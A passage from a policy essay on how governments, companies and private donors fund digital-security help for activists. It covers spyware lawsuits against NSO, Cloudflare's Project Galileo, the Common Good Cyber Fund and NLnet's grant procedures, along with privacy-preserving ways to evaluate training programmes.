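Apple's free service therefore creates work for other organisations. Apple refers people to Access Now's 24-hour Digital Security Helpline. After the large round of warnings in August 2026, Access Now and the security company iVerify both had a spike in requests for help, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Apple mass-alerts users to mercenary spyware*. Paying for more helpline staff would make the warnings more useful and probably help more people than paying for another detection app.

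Apple says it knows of no successful spyware attack on a phone in Lockdown Mode, and this claim now has some outside support. MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked* (2026) quotes Amnesty's Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, whose laboratory had also seen no evidence of one, though that does not establish the title's claim that it has never happened.

Free website protection has also reached a large scale. Cloudflare, a US company that carries and filters internet traffic, started Project Galileo in 2014 to keep nonprofit and news sites online during attacks. The project protects more than 3,400 sites in 120 countries, according to Woolbright, Funk and Bennett in *Celebrating 12 years of Project Galileo*. That is more than eight times the 405 sites that DRL's grantee was protecting at the end of 2019. Not all of Project Galileo's sites belong to people at risk. The users Cloudflare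 highlighted in 2026 include a Czech database of lost pets as well as Cuban and Chinese news outlets.

SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare blocked 38.5 billion attacks on civil society groups* (2026) reports that the project blocked an average of 105 million attacks a day, 81.7% of which were floods of traffic. That is about 31,000 attacks per site per day, so Cloudflare is presumably counting individual malicious requests rather than separate campaigns. The figure shows that the service blocks a lot of traffic, but not how many sites would have gone offline without it. Journalists in exile faced malicious traffic at nearly four times the rate for journalism organisations overall.

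Cloudflare also relies on 59 civil society partners, which volunteer their time to review every application, often several a day. If a funding cut closed some of these groups, applicants might wait longer for protection even if Cloudflare had plenty of capacity.

The main weakness of company protection is that the company can change its mind or give in to a government. Apple has removed VPN apps from its Chinese and Russian stores at the authorities' request. The same company that warns a Russian journalist about spyware may also make it harder for her to get around censorship.

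### How far private donations go

Private donors can move quickly and choose causes that a government would avoid. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Fund* accepts applications all year and usually reviews them in four to six weeks. That is much faster than OTF's 2026 research call, although OTF also has an emergency fund.

The Human Rights Foundation's fund made eight grants in its first round, ten in May 2026 and six in November. It does not announce amounts, but says a grant will typically not exceed $200,000. If all 24 grants had been for that amount, the total would be $4.8 million, or 12% of OTF's 2026 appropriation. The real total may be far lower, since some are only travel grants, but the count may also leave some out because grantees can ask the foundation not to announce them.

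| Source | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| US internet freedom minimum, including OTF | $78.4m | Fiscal year 2026 | Tools, training, research and advocacy |
| Human Rights Foundation's AI fund | Roughly $4.8m at most, for announced grants | November 2025 to November 2026 | AI tools, training and research for activists |
| Tor's crowdfunding round | $174,536 distributed | 2026 | Small privacy and internet freedom projects |
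| Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations | More than $18m | Announced in June 2026 | AI in the public interest generally |
| Digital Freedom Fund | €5m | Since 2018 | Lawsuits over digital rights in Europe |

The Humanity AI figure comes from fundsforNGOs' *Humanity AI Launches $18 Million Fund to Support Public-Interest AI Initiatives* (2026). The fund covers education and labour rights, so only part of it, if any, will pay for defensive tools.

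Several grants from the Human Rights Foundation (HRF) address problems that activists have with private AI. *HRF's AI Fund Supports 10 Innovative Projects* (2026) lists a developer who compresses large open-weight models to run on ordinary laptops and phones. Another grantee, The Ark, offers people in East Africa an assistant they can pay for in bitcoin by the task or the day, without a credit card or monthly subscription. The Open Anonymity Project lets people send questions to commercial chatbots without revealing who is asking. Maple AI received a grant in each of the first two rounds.

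Most of the 18 grants in those rounds were for creating or improving AI tools and teaching people to use them. None was for spyware forensics, protection from facial recognition or deepfake detection. These choices are reasonable for an AI fund, but they reflect donors' usual preference for new things. The fund also focuses on people under authoritarian governments, so a protester in Minneapolis or London might not qualify.

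Small donors have given much less than the coverage suggests. TechRadar's *Forget big donors* presents the Tor round as proof that a crowd can pay for internet freedom. The round raised over $200,000 for ten privacy tools, but according to Tor Project's *Funding internet freedom together*, the 580 donors made 662 contributions averaging $41. That is about $27,000, roughly a seventh of the total. Most of the rest presumably came from the matching pool. Tor Project's *A new way to fund internet freedom* lists the pool's backers, including the cryptocurrency app Cake Wallet and Zcash Community Grants.

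The round divided the pool by quadratic funding, a formula that rewards projects for having many supporters. The standard version adds up the square roots of all the donations to a project and squares the sum to get the project's target. The pool then pays the difference between the target and the donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the target is 100² = $10,000, so the project could receive $9,900 in matching money. If one person gives $100, the target is (√100)² = $100, so there is no match. When the pool is too small to cover every match, the organisers scale all the matches down.

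Matching donations gives ordinary supporters a say in where larger sums go. But it favours projects with many supporters who can donate safely, and an activist in Iran may not want to leave a record of giving to a privacy project. Useful work such as a software library that other developers rely on, or a translation into a minority language, may have few supporters. Someone could also split a donation among several false identities to increase the match, which is harder to catch when the organisers have promised donors privacy.

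### Export controls, sanctions and the NSO case

Regulators can restrict companies that no defensive tool will stop. The US Commerce Department put NSO Group on its Entity List in November 2021, so American suppliers need a licence to sell the company most technology. The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) still described NSO as blacklisted in June 2026. The listing does not prohibit NSO from selling Pegasus to other governments, and Pegasus infected the Serbian student's phone four years after the listing took effect. The listing may have reduced NSO's sales, but it did not end the trade.

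Sanctions go further because they cut a company off from American banks and customers. In 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned people and companies linked to Intellexa, which sells the spyware Predator, but in December 2025 it removed three of the people from the list. *Markets matter* (Messieh, 2024) describes Intellexa as a complex web of holding companies and vendors. Such a business can move contracts to an unsanctioned part of itself, so officials have to keep investigating and updating the sanctions.

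Limits on a government's own purchases have loopholes as well. President Biden's executive order of March 2023 barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that posed a significant security risk or that foreign governments had misused against activists and journalists. It did not ban all commercial spyware, and the Paragon contract shows how much the order's effect depends on the officials who decide whether a product is acceptable.

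WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO for targeting about 1,400 users in 2019 is the best-documented attempt to hold a spyware maker responsible in court. A jury awarded $167 million in punitive damages in 2025. *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025) reports that the judge found this amount excessive, cut it to $4 million and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users. The reduced sum is less than $3,000 per targeted person. Apple says spyware attacks of this kind cost millions of dollars, so the damages alone may not deter a company with government customers.

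The injunction could have mattered more, but it has proved difficult to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, accused NSO of a new campaign of malicious links and asked the judge to hold it in contempt. Smalley's *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (2026) reports that the judge refused on 16 October. A Meta investigator had identified 23 accounts with technical signs that the company associated with NSO, but WhatsApp would not give details of how he had found them. The judge said WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by withholding those details and had not provided clear and convincing evidence.

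The ruling did not establish that NSO had obeyed the injunction. WhatsApp feared that spyware makers would use the details to avoid detection, and Apple had dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. Access Now's Natalia Krapiva warned that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity" for the industry. But a court can hardly punish a company without giving it a fair chance to challenge the evidence. In *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*, Rijo (2026) asks whether platforms can enforce spyware bans without exposing how they detect violations.

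### When public money adds something

Independent forensics can partly solve WhatsApp's problem. A laboratory that examines a victim's phone can testify about what it found without revealing how WhatsApp tracks suspicious accounts. The laboratory may still want to protect some of its own methods, but it gives the court a second source of evidence. Forensic findings can also lead companies to act. After Amnesty reported in December 2024 that Serbian authorities had used Cellebrite's equipment to unlock activists' phones, Cellebrite stopped some of its Serbian customers from using its products. New NoviSpy infections appeared anyway, so victims still needed analysts.

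Forensics is also hard to fund from other sources. A company has little reason to pay for investigations of its products that it cannot control, and victims can rarely afford them. Emergency help is hard to fund too, because demand can jump in a day when Apple sends out warnings. In Philea's *From the sidelines to the frontlines* (2025), two members of CANVAS ask foundations for flexible emergency money, for anything from security audits to legal aid. Foundations should provide some of it, particularly where the threat comes from a government that also funds tools, but a helpline that must stay open every night needs a steadier income than occasional grants.

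Companies and donors both tend to neglect maintenance and translation, which are less dramatic. Big companies maintain the open code they use themselves, but they have less reason to support a library that only small privacy tools need. Cloudflare published its Project Galileo announcement in 11 languages, none of them Arabic, Persian or Swahili. This illustrates who gets left out when a company translates for its main markets, though one blog post is little evidence about the service itself. The Ark's grant includes translation, so private donors fill some of this gap.

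Public money adds less where a free service already works. A government that paid to protect websites from floods of traffic would mostly duplicate Cloudflare's free service, Project Galileo. The exceptions would be funding a backup in case Cloudflare withdrew, or supporting groups that Cloudflare's partners had turned down. The government could probably achieve more by paying those partners for the time they spend reviewing applications. A private fund is already willing to take risks on new AI assistants for activists, so a public fund could wait until people are using one and then pay for audits and running costs.

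Whether regulation can replace a tool depends largely on who supplies the threat. Export controls and lawsuits might affect a spyware company that needs American technology or banks. They do very little to China's firewall, so people behind it need circumvention tools whatever Western regulators do. The available software offers very little protection from facial recognition by street cameras, so limits on what companies may sell and what police may do are more promising there, at least in countries with independent courts.

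Lawsuits to enforce such limits are a good use of private money, since a government is unlikely to pay people to sue it. The Digital Freedom Fund approved 13 grants worth a total of €370,000 in November 2025 (Vink, 2025, *Winter 2025/2026 update on new grants*). The average grant was about €28,000, roughly a third of the cost of employing one forensic analyst for a year at OTF's research stipend. A successful case could protect everyone the police would otherwise have scanned, but cases may take years and can fail.

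A government can also refuse to buy from companies whose customers spy on journalists. This requires no grant money, but it means giving up products its own police may want.

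## How could a public fund avoid the failures of earlier ones?

A government that funds defensive tools must decide who holds the money, who picks the grantees and how to tell whether the grants worked. The Common Good Cyber Fund and the EU's Next Generation Internet both keep ministers at some distance from individual grants. Neither exists mainly to fund defensive tools, but their published procedures are detailed enough to assess whether they would prevent the failures of the American programmes.

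### The Common Good Cyber Fund

The Common Good Cyber Fund pools money from several donors and awards it to cybersecurity nonprofits. Internet Society Foundation's *Common Good Cyber Fund Grant Program* lists the foreign ministries of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom as donors. Craig Newmark Philanthropies and the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, also contribute. The foundation, which is the society's grant-making arm, selects the grantees. Under the Internet Society's (2026) strategy, donors have representatives on an advisory committee, but the committee does not choose grants.

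The fund began in late 2025 with $1.9 million in one-year grants to invited nonprofits. Its first open call closed on 4 August 2026, and on 2 December the foundation announced the $3.85 million for 14 nonprofits over two years. Afonso counts five grants for shared security infrastructure, seven for protecting people and organisations under serious threat, and two for coordination and standards. Access Now received $300,000, the maximum, mostly to strengthen local help desks, partly through smaller grants of its own. ARTICLE 19, a free expression group, received the same amount for emergency help, security assessments, training and research on threats to exiles. Each of these two grants comes to $150,000 a year, which is less than two analysts would cost at OTF's research stipend.

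These are operating grants, so they can pay for the staff and upkeep that donors often neglect. The paperwork, however, suits established organisations. The Internet Society Foundation's *Common Good Cyber Fund Grant Program Application Guide* (2026) asks for two years of audited accounts, or the closest equivalent, and a list of institutional funders with the amounts they give. A new student group would struggle to produce the accounts, and a prosecutor could use the list to enforce a foreign-agent law. Small groups can instead get money through a larger grantee such as Access Now, but the grantee then has to choose, pay and supervise them.

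The fund's location exposes it to US sanctions. It has no US government donor, but Global Affairs Canada's *Common Good Cyber Fund* record shows that Canada's contribution goes to the Internet Society in Fredericksburg, in the United States. If the US Treasury sanctioned a grantee, as it did Autistici/Inventati, the fund would have to stop paying that grantee even if all five governments objected.

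### Next Generation Internet and NLnet

The European Commission runs Next Generation Internet (NGI) through intermediaries, which hold open calls and pass on most of the money in small grants. In *Benchmarking the Impact of the Next Generation Internet Initiative*, Valayer (2024) puts NGI's spending at about €140 million over five years for more than 1,000 projects. NLnet, a Dutch foundation that is one of the intermediaries, reports in *Transitioning from NGI to Open Internet Stack* (2026) that it had funded 1,215 projects from almost 8,500 applications to its main NGI programmes, or about one in seven.

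NLnet's *Restack Guide for Applicants* sets out the procedure for Restack, the programme that follows NGI:

1. Staff reject proposals that break fixed rules. For example, research and development must be the main aim.
2. They score the rest for technical quality (30%), relevance and impact (40%) and value for money (30%). A proposal needs more than 5 points out of 7 to continue.
3. They question the remaining applicants, check their claims and rank the revised plans.
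4. An unpaid committee of outside experts checks the winners. At least two members look at each project's eligibility and budget.

A first grant from NLnet cannot exceed €50,000, which limits the loss if a project fails. Developers who complete one project can apply for up to €150,000 for the next, and NLnet may make part of the payment depend on an independent security audit. The outside committee checks only the projects that staff have selected, so it can stop a bad grant but would not notice if staff kept rejecting a good applicant.

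The process is also slow for anyone facing a new threat. In August, NLnet (2026) announced that it had chosen 60 projects from the 599 proposals to its February call. The chosen projects included a graphics chip, a translation of microscope software and work on wheelchair protocols. A few could help people at risk during a shutdown, such as a handheld radio messenger and a Wi-Fi network that people can set up without engineers. NGI's broad portfolio is good for open technology in general, but a government could not count the whole budget as protection for activists.

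Valayer's study, which Gartner Consulting carried out for the Commission, surveyed grantees and estimated that 74% of projects continued after their first NGI grant. The stated 5% margin of error covers chance differences between samples, but people who had abandoned their projects may have been less likely to reply. Some projects continued with more NGI money, since about 32% received further funding and NGI supplied 68% of it. The study gives a fair idea of whether developers kept working, but continued work doesn't show that a project made anyone safer.

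Funding through NLnet has not been steady either. NLnet closed its last call for the NGI Zero Commons Fund on 1 June 2026, paused most applications over the summer, and reopened in September under a new EU initiative called the Open Internet Stack. The old fund had €21.6 million, according to NLnet's *NGI Zero Commons Fund Background information*. When NLnet won the contract for the new fund, Restack, it reported a budget of €10 million (NLnet 2026), of which only €7 million is for grants.

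Michiel Leenaars, NLnet's strategy director, told Ströbele Romero in *Any dependency is a bad thing* that there was no new budget for 2027 and that the next opportunity might be the EU budget starting in 2028. That interview took place before the European Commission published its plans for open source in June. The Commission has since promised, in its *open source strategy*, to expand the Open Internet Stack and create a separate instrument for maintenance. *Europe turns to Open Source for independence*, a commentator's summary on dri.es, mentions around €2 billion over seven years. If that money comes from the budget starting in 2028, it will not help a developer whose grant runs out in 2027.

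The gap may be shorter than Leenaars feared. By October he was also leading another programme, OIS Rebase, according to APC's *Michiel Leenaars unpacks the Next Generation Internet Zero transition*. But NLnet's position shows that an intermediary can choose its grantees freely and still depend on one large funder to survive.

### Protecting the budget and the board

OTF depended on one agency for nearly all its money. Suppose five governments paid equal shares of a fund, and each had a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year. If they decided independently, the fund would have a 41% chance of losing at least one donor that year, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing all five. In practice, a recession or a turn against foreign aid could lead several to withdraw at once. Even so, a fund can plan for losing a fifth of its income much more easily than for losing all of it.

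Pooling money slows decisions and may make them more timid. Five foreign ministries have to agree on what the fund is for, and any of them may dislike a grant for investigating spyware that its own police use. Donors could agree on the purpose and give up the right to veto individual grants. A ministry that cannot accept this may give less or stay out.

Multi-year commitments address the complaint that support for tools often ends just as people start to rely on them. Canada has committed $5 million (presumably Canadian) from December 2025 to March 2030. But committed money may still go unpaid. USAGM withheld funds from OTF that Congress had already appropriated. It is safer for donors to pay in advance and for the fund to sign only grants it can already cover.

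That rule leaves money idle and makes it harder for a later parliament to withdraw from a fund that performs badly. Long grants also reduce flexibility. If a fund spends $12 million a year entirely on three-year grants, with a third of them ending each year, it can redirect only $4 million a year. It would need a separate emergency reserve to respond to a new kind of spyware.

A board outside ministerial control would make a takeover like Michael Pack's harder. OTF's board survived in court, but most of its projects stopped anyway, so independence helps much less if the board doesn't control the money. Independence also weakens democratic accountability, since voters cannot remove a board that wastes money or favours its friends. Parliament could keep the power to set the fund's purpose, approve its budget and order audits, while board members serve fixed terms and publish reasons for their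 grants. NLnet's conflict rules are also worth copying. They bar members of its review committee, along with their employers, co-workers and relatives, from applying to Restack.

### Choosing grants

A public fund could reserve a fixed share of its budget for maintenance, to protect this work from donors' preference for new tools. Restack, for example, requires research and development to be a project's main aim, which would probably exclude a proposal to keep a good VPN patched and running. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had asked the EU for maintenance funding and welcomed the Commission's planned instrument. Little evidence shows how large the share should be. If it is too large, the fund may keep funding obsolete tools, and applicants may relabel new features as maintenance. Maintainers should therefore have to show that people or other tools still depend on their software.

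Maintenance grants also need sensible rules on AI use. NLnet's *Apply for funding before November 3rd 2026* (2026) states that work mostly generated by language models is not eligible. This may spare reviewers a lot of poor code, but a small team facing many AI-found flaws may need AI to write some of the fixes. A fund would do better to pay for AI-written fixes if a named developer has reviewed and tested each one.

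Independent audits before release would have exposed Haystack's flaws. NLnet ties its audit rule to the size of the grant, which makes financial sense because a €50,000 audit would double the cost of a first project. But a flaw in a cheap messaging app can lead to a user's imprisonment as easily as a flaw in an expensive one. The fund should therefore require an audit before release whenever a serious flaw could expose someone to arrest. This would delay good tools, possibly until after the protest or election they were meant for. The fund should let developers release urgent security fixes first and have them audited afterwards.

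Neither Restack's scoring criteria nor the Common Good Cyber Fund's published selection criteria mention misuse. DRL reviewed this risk, but its form had no fixed scoring system. A new fund could publish a few questions that every applicant must answer, covering whether the tool would give criminals something they cannot already get, whether police could turn it on protesters with small changes, and what would happen if its trained model or private data leaked. Applicants would learn to write the answers reviewers wanted, and a rigid score could force reviewers to reject a valuable anonymity tool. Reviewers should therefore be able to approve a risky tool if they explain why its benefits outweigh the risk. They should also be able to withhold details that would help an attacker.

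People at risk should have some say in the grants, because they may notice obvious problems that engineers miss, such as encrypted email that cannot send attachments. The Common Good Cyber Fund plans to include people from civil society and journalism among its outside reviewers, but those reviewers may not be at risk themselves. A fund could go further and let a panel of activists and local trainers reject any tool they considered unusable or unsafe, while security specialists judged the code.

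Such a panel would take time to recruit and should be paid. Its members will know many applicants, and some will want money for their own organisations, so they need to leave the room for those decisions. Publishing members' names could endanger them, but secrecy makes favouritism harder to detect, so an independent auditor should at least be able to check who took part and what interests they declared.

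### Learning what works without tracking users

The Internet Society Foundation's *Common Good Cyber Fund Evaluation Framework and Grantee Reporting Metrics Guide* (2026) asks grantees what percentage of the people they helped have started using new security practices or tools. The percentage includes only people who agree to give anonymous feedback. This protects them, but it can make the result misleading. Suppose a grantee trains 100 people, 40 agree to answer, and 30 of them report using a new tool. The reported share is 75%, but the share among all 100 could be from 30% to 90%. The fund should publish the percentage together with the number of people who did not answer.

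The guide also includes a question about whether people feel safer, and correctly describes this as a measure of perception. A bad course could make people feel safer and take more risks. A fund needs a comparison group to find out what training changes. This is easiest to arrange when more people want a course than it can take. The fund can then assign places by lottery, offer everyone else a place six months later, and compare the two groups before the second course begins.

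Suppose 20% of people use a secure messenger without training, and the fund wants to detect a rise to 30%. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

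The trial therefore needs about 580 people altogether. If a quarter of participants cannot be reached at the end, it has to start with about 775.

Randomising individuals works badly when colleagues share what they learn or have to choose a messaging app together. The fund can instead draw lots between whole organisations. Colleagues tend to behave alike, so ten people from one office provide less information than ten strangers. The evaluator therefore multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of people per organisation and r measures how alike colleagues are, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (identical).

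| Design | People in each group | Organisations in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Lots between individuals | 290 | not applicable |
| Lots between organisations of 10, r = 0.05 | about 420 | 42 |
| Lots between organisations of 10, r = 0.2 | about 810 | 81 |
| Lots between individuals, with coin-flip answers | about 1,470 | not applicable |

USAID's Greater Internet Freedom project included more than 100 organisations. It could have run the trial in the second row if nearly all of them had agreed to take part, but it was too small for the trial in the third row. A smaller fund would have to combine several rounds of training or look only for larger effects.

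Randomising organisations helps protect privacy because the evaluator needs to know only how many people in each organisation answered and how many said yes, not who uses the messenger. Staff can answer on unsigned slips and send in the two totals under a code number. If all ten people in an office said yes, the totals would still expose everyone there, so the evaluator should keep each organisation's totals outside the country and publish only the combined results.

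The coin-flip method in the last row protects individual answers. Each person privately tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 30% of people use the messenger, about 65% will say "yes", and fewer than half of those will be users, so someone who steals the answers cannot be sure about any one "yes". The evaluator can still work out the overall rate, but the trial needs about five times as many people. A "no" does reveal that the person does not use the messenger, but this is usually less dangerous.

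A fund can answer some questions without involving users. It can test VPNs from inside a censored network, measure how long a helpline takes to reply, and run deepfake detectors on new files. It could reserve trials for expensive decisions, such as whether to repeat a training programme in ten more countries.

Nobody should have to join a trial to get urgent help. It would be wrong to put an activist with an infected phone on a waiting list just to create a comparison group. Participants should know which governments are paying, what the evaluator will record and who could demand the records. They should be able to refuse the survey and still take the course. An organisation's director can agree to host a trial but cannot consent for the staff, who may find it hard to refuse in front of their employer.

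Signed consent forms would create a list of names, which the rest of the design avoids. Spoken consent, recorded only as a count, is safer but harder to audit, so an independent adviser from the region should check how the trainers obtain it. The adviser should also be able to stop the trial if police start asking about the course or a new law makes the messenger illegal. The evaluator would then destroy the data collected so far, even if the fund had already paid for most of the trial.
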